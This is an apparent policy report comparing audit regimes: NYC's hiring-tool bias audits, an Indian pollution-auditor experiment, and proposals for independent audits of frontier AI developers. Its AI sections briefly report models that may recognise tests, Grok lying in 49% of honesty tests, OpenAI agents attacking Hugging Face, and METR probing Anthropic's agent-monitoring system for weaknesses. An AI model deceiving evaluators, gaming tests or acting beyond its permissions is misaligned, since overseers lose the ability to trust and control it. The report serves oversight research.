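Unlike SB 53, which leaves AI developers to choose most of the tests they promise to run, New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what auditors of hiring software must calculate. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain tools and publish the results. But each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. Researchers have found few published audits, and nobody seems to have shown that the audits changed who gets hired.

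### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), these are tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to help employers assess candidates, and that "substantially" assist or replace human judgment. The department, which enforces the law, defines "substantially" narrowly in its rules. A tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way.

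The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but only if the person has applied for a specific job or is up for promotion. It therefore doesn't cover software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply. The job must also be linked to an office in the city.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a direct financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. The city does not approve auditors, so the employer or vendor can choose and pay its own. The employer must then post a summary of the audit on its website that gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results.

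At least 10 business days before using a tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general statement on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, but the employer does not have to offer everyone assessment by a person instead, or tell rejected candidates why the tool scored them as it did.

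The city's penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. It also notes that the real maximum is unclear, because the law does not specify whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

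The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 120 of 300 men and 60 of 200 women, the women's impact ratio is

(60 ÷ 200) / (120 ÷ 300) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

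Under a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The tool in the example falls below that threshold, but selecting just four more women would bring it to 0.8. The rule doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law, because an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio by showing that the tool measures something the job requires, and an employer with a higher ratio could still lose a lawsuit.

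Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking anti-discrimination laws. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes news stories from 2023 that nevertheless said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

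### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The researchers chose 391 employers at random from a list based largely on firms that had hired Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, which turned up two more audit reports.

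| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Nobody outside the 391 firms knows how many of them used a covered tool, so the share that broke the law is unknown. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a Barcelona employment agency, comes close to putting that share at 95% when it describes all 391 as covered employers.

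Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants, and their hiring processes look the same to an applicant. One gives the score 51% of the weight in its decisions and an interview 49%, so the law applies. The other weights them equally, so it needs no audit as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule its interviewers.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it has decided not to publish. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers can email notices to applicants, and the students did not apply for any jobs. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some of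 them were probably right.

The low numbers are still a problem for a law intended to inform job seekers. Either most of these employers were outside its scope, in which case it covers too little of the hiring software in use, or they were covered and many were ignoring it. What employers did publish could also be hard to find. Students often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages, and the audits they did find explained too little to help anyone decide whether to apply.

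### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting audits and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger rules. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' earlier collection looked much better, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8.

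These results conflict less than they appear to, because one is a count of audits and the other is a count of ratios. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports, with an average of about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. The comparison is rough because a report can contain several audits. Still, an employer could truthfully describe almost all its ratios as good even if one group of applicants did badly.

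Many of the ratios are also uncertain, since applicants don't have to give their race or sex, and employers aren't allowed to guess it for an audit. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group and the tool had rejected them. When they instead assumed that unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure was 28%. Auditors are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which most often excludes Indigenous applicants.

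The calculation for scoring tools has a different weakness. It compares the shares of each group that score above the median, so it can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, it interviews 13.3% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio of those interview rates is 0.375.

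An employer can also rely on an audit that pools its data with those of other firms using the same tool. If an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, its ratio is 0.6. If the other firms together select 450 of 900 men and 430 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues think that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. This is probably legal, but readers can't tell from such an audit how the tool treats applicants to one company.

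The Barcelona study found a similar problem with averages. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the ratio for shortlisting was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. A New York audit of a shortlisting tool would examine the shortlist, not just the final hires, so *Applied and Filtered* somewhat overstates what such an audit would miss. However, the city lets auditors combine different kinds of jobs, which could hide the same gaps.

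If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, but the city has set no standards for that data. One audit in Gerchick and colleagues' collection used scores from a random-number generator, so it can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published an assessment of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

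In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The 17 problems are not proven violations, and one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

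The city had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU. It could therefore find poor audits in its review, but not employers that used a covered tool and published nothing. The Comptroller's comparison is damaging because the city missed so much even among the companies that were easiest to check.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the right department. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to complain to the employer. Even a working phone line would have limited value, because applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives to the software's score.

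### What has changed since

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, and more use of the city's technology office to review audits. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renewed their audits every year.

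The department would not investigate why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises, because handling complaints better won't help the department find tools that nobody knows to complain about. The Comptroller thought the department could look for violations proactively, but Wright and colleagues say the law doesn't give it the power to do so.

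As of August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers that enforcement could tighten if the department carried out the recommendations. The department's web page on the law invites complaints about employers that skip the audit, but it may have done so before the Comptroller's report.

Since the report, the New York City Council has passed one related law, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. The law does not amend Local Law 144 or set a date for completing the study.

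A change in federal reporting rules could cause more problems for the audits. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) requires auditors to compare the groups that employers must report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that reporting requirement, and in December the commission voted 2–1 to end it, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). Employers might now argue that the city law no longer requires auditors to compare any groups. The city could avoid this argument by listing the groups in its own law.

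The EEOC has also been preparing to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026. The city's formula does not depend on the rule, but without it a published ratio of 0.75 would worry an employer's lawyers less.

### Whether the audits change hiring

Defenders of the law can point to the auditing work it has created. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 firms that had audited hiring tools under it, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that an auditing company built for the purpose. The law has also made public some figures that employers would otherwise have had little reason to disclose. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers pause to measure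 what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them that, because of the law, it did not use such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere.

Removing the software may or may not have helped applicants. If the company's recruiters are more biased than the software, hiring became less fair. Employers don't have to publish an impact ratio for human decisions, so job seekers can't compare the recruiters with the software.

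No study seems to have measured whether the audits reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that the law makes this impossible to know, since employers can decide that it doesn't apply to them and the city keeps no central collection of audits. It is also hard to compare audits over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Better ratios in later years could mean that vendors had improved their tools, or that employers with bad results had stopped publishing them.

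The evidence about incentives is better, and much of it is discouraging. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Interviewees also said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths line. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider a city fine less dangerous than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination case.

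As a rough example, suppose an audit finds a ratio of 0.75, and publishing it adds a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the employer $2 million. The expected cost of publishing is then $100,000. If the fine for hiding the audit is $547,500, an employer that cares only about money will hide it unless the chance of being caught is above about 18%. The employer could avoid both costs by fixing the tool, but it would be much cheaper to reduce the weight of the tool's score until the law no longer applies.

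The law therefore gives an employer a reason to buy a fairer tool only if the employer expects to publish the results, or at least expects someone to check. Vendors have a similar reason to improve their products if enough buyers ask for good impact ratios, but the published audits can't show whether buyers do. Stricter enforcement would help, as would Gerchick and colleagues' proposal that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool. Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio and covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. A minimum ratio would keep the worst tools out of use, but it would also increase the temptation to choose data that raises a tool's ratio from 0.75 to 0.8.

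Illinois and Connecticut have created different incentives. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, so an employer can't avoid liability by publishing nothing. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. However, it allows courts to consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. This would give employers some reason to test their tools and fix any bias they find, since the records could help them in court.

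## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In New York City, employers and software vendors choose and pay the firms that audit hiring tools. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors too. An auditor who reports bad news therefore risks losing the client. The best evidence on whether a different arrangement makes auditors more honest comes from an experiment with factories in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Someone other than the factory picked the auditor, paid the fee and checked the results. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

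### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for filing false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid them, and the regulator's review of their reports was mostly a formality.

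Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one. They assigned each of these 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

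Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect to be checked. Those auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
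|---|---|---|
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors reported some plants as just below the limit when those plants were in fact much cleaner, apparently because making up a passing figure cost less than taking a measurement.

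In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. They found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. The improvement is therefore not explained by better auditors joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. The improvement came mostly from cleaner waste water, and air pollution hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

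The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when it was above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it.

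The experiment can't show how much each part of the scheme contributed, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped. But the researchers think the parts depend on one another. Suppose, for example, that an honest but unfavorable report costs an auditor a client worth $30,000, while a false one puts a $300,000 certificate at risk. An auditor who cares only about money will lie unless the chance of detection is above 10%. If someone else assigns the clients, honesty costs the auditor nothing, and even a small chance of detection is enough to deter lying, unless the plant offers a bribe. Without any re-checks, though, an assigned auditor could take a bribe, or skip the measurements and keep the fee.

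The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They raised the central fund themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a compulsory fee. It was also too short to show whether plants would eventually learn to bribe the people doing the re-checks.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat scheme relied on an agreed method of measurement and a legal limit, and most measurements of AI models have neither. An engineer could sample the same pipe ten days after the auditor and expect a broadly similar result. Two teams that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may disagree because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities, or because the model recognises one of the tests. The team that reports less danger may be dishonest or just less skilled. A bonus for accuracy requires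 a correct answer to compare the auditor's report with, and these tests may not have one.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests separating the questions evaluators can already answer reliably from those they can't. It also proposes letting evaluators conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

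Many of the facts an AI auditor needs are easier to check, such as whether a developer ran the tests its safety framework requires, whether it finished them before launch, and how much of its AI agents' activity it monitors. A second auditor could examine the same records, so re-checking a random fifth of these answers would work much as it did in Gujarat. Re-checking would also work for hiring audits, since anyone with the data can recalculate an impact ratio.

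Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a pool of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms were auditing plants in the first year of the experiment, and more auditors were interested in the new scheme than it could use. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer. Kalkar and colleagues note that the people qualified to do it overlap heavily with the developers' staff and contractors, and often share their social circles and ideas about risk. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it, even if someone else pays for the audit.

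An auditor also needs time to understand how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as it is in financial auditing. Learning about a company with thousands of AI agents and its own monitoring software would probably be expensive too. But a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the client.

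### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has built a large audit system in which the company being audited still chooses the auditor. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to the data and premises it needs. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will fix the problems or why it won't.

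These safeguards resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. A platform that can't pay more for a good result this year can still hire a more lenient firm next year. The comparison may be too harsh, since a global accounting firm has a more valuable reputation to protect than a small environmental laboratory. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few firms, but they think American experience shows that these incentives are not enough without a regulator's oversight. The European Commission provides some oversight, because it can investigate a platform itself and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

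Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks their systems create. No number defines "reasonable", so an auditor who wants to keep a client can judge the client's measures generously without writing anything false. A re-check would easily expose an invented pollution reading, but a generous judgement would be much harder to detect.

### Whether companies act on outside evaluations

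Outsiders already test many frontier models, but the developer usually invites or hires them and tends to set the terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside testers received early versions of GPT-5 but needed OpenAI's approval to publish their findings before the launch. After the launch, they could publish independent tests of the released model without approval.

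The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how companies responded to third-party tests. Its four researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings that might reveal a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk.

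For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, they found no adequate public response from the company. A response counted as adequate only if the company publicly described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the evaluation for it.

A company would fail this strict test if it fixed a flaw quietly, or if it announced the fix without mentioning who found the flaw. So the figure doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the warnings. But even if they had quietly fixed half of the 154, 77 of the 179 findings, or 43%, would still have lacked an adequate response. Outsiders can't tell how many quiet fixes there were, which is a weakness in a system meant to let them check.

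Governments also put little pressure on the companies. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action. In Gujarat, the plants most likely to be punished cut pollution the most, but AI developers have so far had much less reason to fear punishment after a bad evaluation.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly argues in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. In Bogen's view, companies would also have to be required to fix the problems, and someone outside the company would have to be told about failed tests.

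### The rival proposals of 2026

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants to make audits of frontier developers rigorous and routine. It works on how to conduct audits but has no power to appoint an auditor or stop a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to confidential information about a developer's safety and security practices. It sets out levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

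Other groups have started working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

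Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has committed to a continuing arrangement. These commitments could solve a problem that Gujarat's auditors didn't have. An AI evaluator sees a developer's internal records only if the developer allows it, whereas the auditors could sample a plant's waste water themselves. So even an evaluator who takes no money from the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

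Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing the evaluators' rights in advance. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and decide what goes in it, and the developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to the government if nobody acted. At present, the developer decides whom to invite and whether to release a model. Kalkar and colleagues say that tensions over publishing already threaten the independence of these evaluations.

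Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed creating an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American brokers fund through fees. It can fine or expel brokers, and an expelled broker can generally no longer deal with the public.

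*AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (International Business Times, 2026) suggests that a common body might let companies coordinate on safety without any of them slowing down alone, which could reduce pressure from rivals. The September reports did not specify who would appoint the body's testers, how much they would see or whether they could block a release. FINRA's power depends on a law that makes brokers join. Without a similar law, an AI developer could leave after a bad result.

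Elon Musk suggested instead that companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skill and would be hard to bribe, but they would profit from delaying a competitor's launch.

Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditors must be financially independent of the developers, but the developers will hire them. California will officially recognise qualified verification organisations but won't require anyone to use them.

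The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further. Its sponsors introduced it in July, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the bill's requirement for outside reviews.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. Every large developer would have to hire an outsider each year to check that it had followed its safety framework. Apart from the fee, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The very largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this organisation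 could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing an order would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. But the emergency power does not cover a model with serious weaknesses that pose no imminent danger, and the verifier could not stop a release.

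A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, even though AI companies would pay it. If it had five clients of equal size, losing one would cost it a fifth of its revenue. To counter that pressure, the bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would discourage leniency, but it would also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by recommending every correction they could think of, which could make the important ones easy to miss.

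Anthropic's proposals changed during the year. In June, the company called for the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also said developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

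Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic called the wording that overrode some state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Dropping the licence would avoid the risk that a slow or politically biased licensing office leaves developers with very few evaluators to choose from. But if the developer picks the evaluator, as in Anthropic's June plan, nobody else would have to confirm that the evaluator was competent or independent. Requiring a court's agreement would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it could delay action when a model is about to cause harm.

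Kalkar and colleagues' proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A separate body would license the evaluators and review a sample of their work, some of it selected at random. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Evaluators could not sell developers advice on fixing the problems they found.

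| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Regulator (could close a plant) |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer or the evaluator's own funders | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Secretary of Commerce, if the danger is imminent |
| Anthropic's October bill | Probably the developer, with no licence needed | Probably the developer | Government, with a court's agreement |
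| Common fund | Fund administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | Regulator or court |

Gujarat already had licensed auditors before the experiment, so there is little reason to think a licence alone would keep an auditor honest. Licensing would help more if the government regularly repeated parts of the audits and revoked the licences of audit firms that had misreported.

### Weak standards and private regulators

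An honest audit proves little if the standard is weak. If Gujarat had quadrupled its particulate limit, honest auditors could have passed many of the same plants without any of them becoming cleaner. AI developers still write most of their own standards. xAI's rule allowed a model to lie in up to half of its honesty tests, so an honest auditor would have passed Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied in 49% of them. An auditor checking Anthropic against its policy in March 2026 could not have faulted it for breaking its general promise to pause, because Anthropic had removed that promise in February.

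The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and leave unclear who has the authority to decide. An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken such a framework. Audits can still expose decoupling. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have established whether the company had assigned risk tiers to its new models, as it had promised. As with SB 53, though, companies may promise less unless someone else sets a minimum.

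The FRONTIER Act would direct a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It would also have verifiers judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is stricter than asking whether the developer kept its own promises, but it is very hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $300 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 3%. No current evaluation can reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% chance, so the result would depend heavily on the judgement of a verifier the developer chose.

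A more ambitious proposal would also have private bodies write many of the rules. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a related model of independent verification organisations, including in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this approach by letting each verifier propose its own tests and methods for the government's approval.

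Private regulators could probably pay more for technical experts than a government agency could, but they might compete to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. A company choosing its own AI regulator could look for a lenient standard as well as a lenient auditor.

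Hadfield and Clark's answer is for the government to watch the outcomes and withdraw the licence of any private regulator that fails to achieve them. This should work for frequent harms, such as fraud or biased hiring decisions, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have a worse record than others. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose two regulators each oversee ten models, and each model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under the strict regulator and 2% under the lenient one. The strict regulator has a 37% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, and the lenient one still has 13%. A government that relied on outcomes could go many years without learning which regulator was lenient, and might learn it only from a catastrophe.

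## The duty to explain automated credit decisions

A duty to explain decisions relies on the people affected to check them, and they already have a reason to do so. An audit, by contrast, covers many decisions at once, and someone has to appoint and pay the auditor. New York City's hiring law creates no duty to explain, but American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, so credit is the longest test of whether such a duty works. The duty has given lenders some reason to avoid models they can't explain, although free software now makes it easy to produce an explanation of almost any model. There is much less evidence that it has made applicants better off.

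### The American rule and complex models

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Senate committee behind the change argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they would have to explain their decisions.

Under Regulation B, which carries out the Act, a lender must state the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its minimum score. But the official commentary on the regulation lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

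These rules suited the scorecards that lenders used at the time, which added or subtracted points for each factor. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of factors in ways that its own developers can't easily follow. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, applied the rules to such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders using them must still give specific reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. Lenders that buy a model from another company have the same duty, as FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* explains.

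The bureau's sample forms list common reasons for a refusal, but its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) stated that a lender could not tick the nearest reason if the real one was missing. For example, if a model refused an applicant because of the applicant's profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law.

In May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular, which appears in its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It probably withdrew the 2023 circular too, since WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* mentions multiple withdrawn items on AI and credit refusals. The bureau was also cutting back its enforcement to what the law strictly required, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025).

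The circulars were not binding, and withdrawing them did not change the law. The Act and Regulation B still required specific reasons in 2026, with no exception for complex models. Refused applicants can sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how their lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents. But a lender deciding how much to spend on explaining its model now has less reason to expect a federal investigation.

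### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Europe's leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her credit standing insufficient. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

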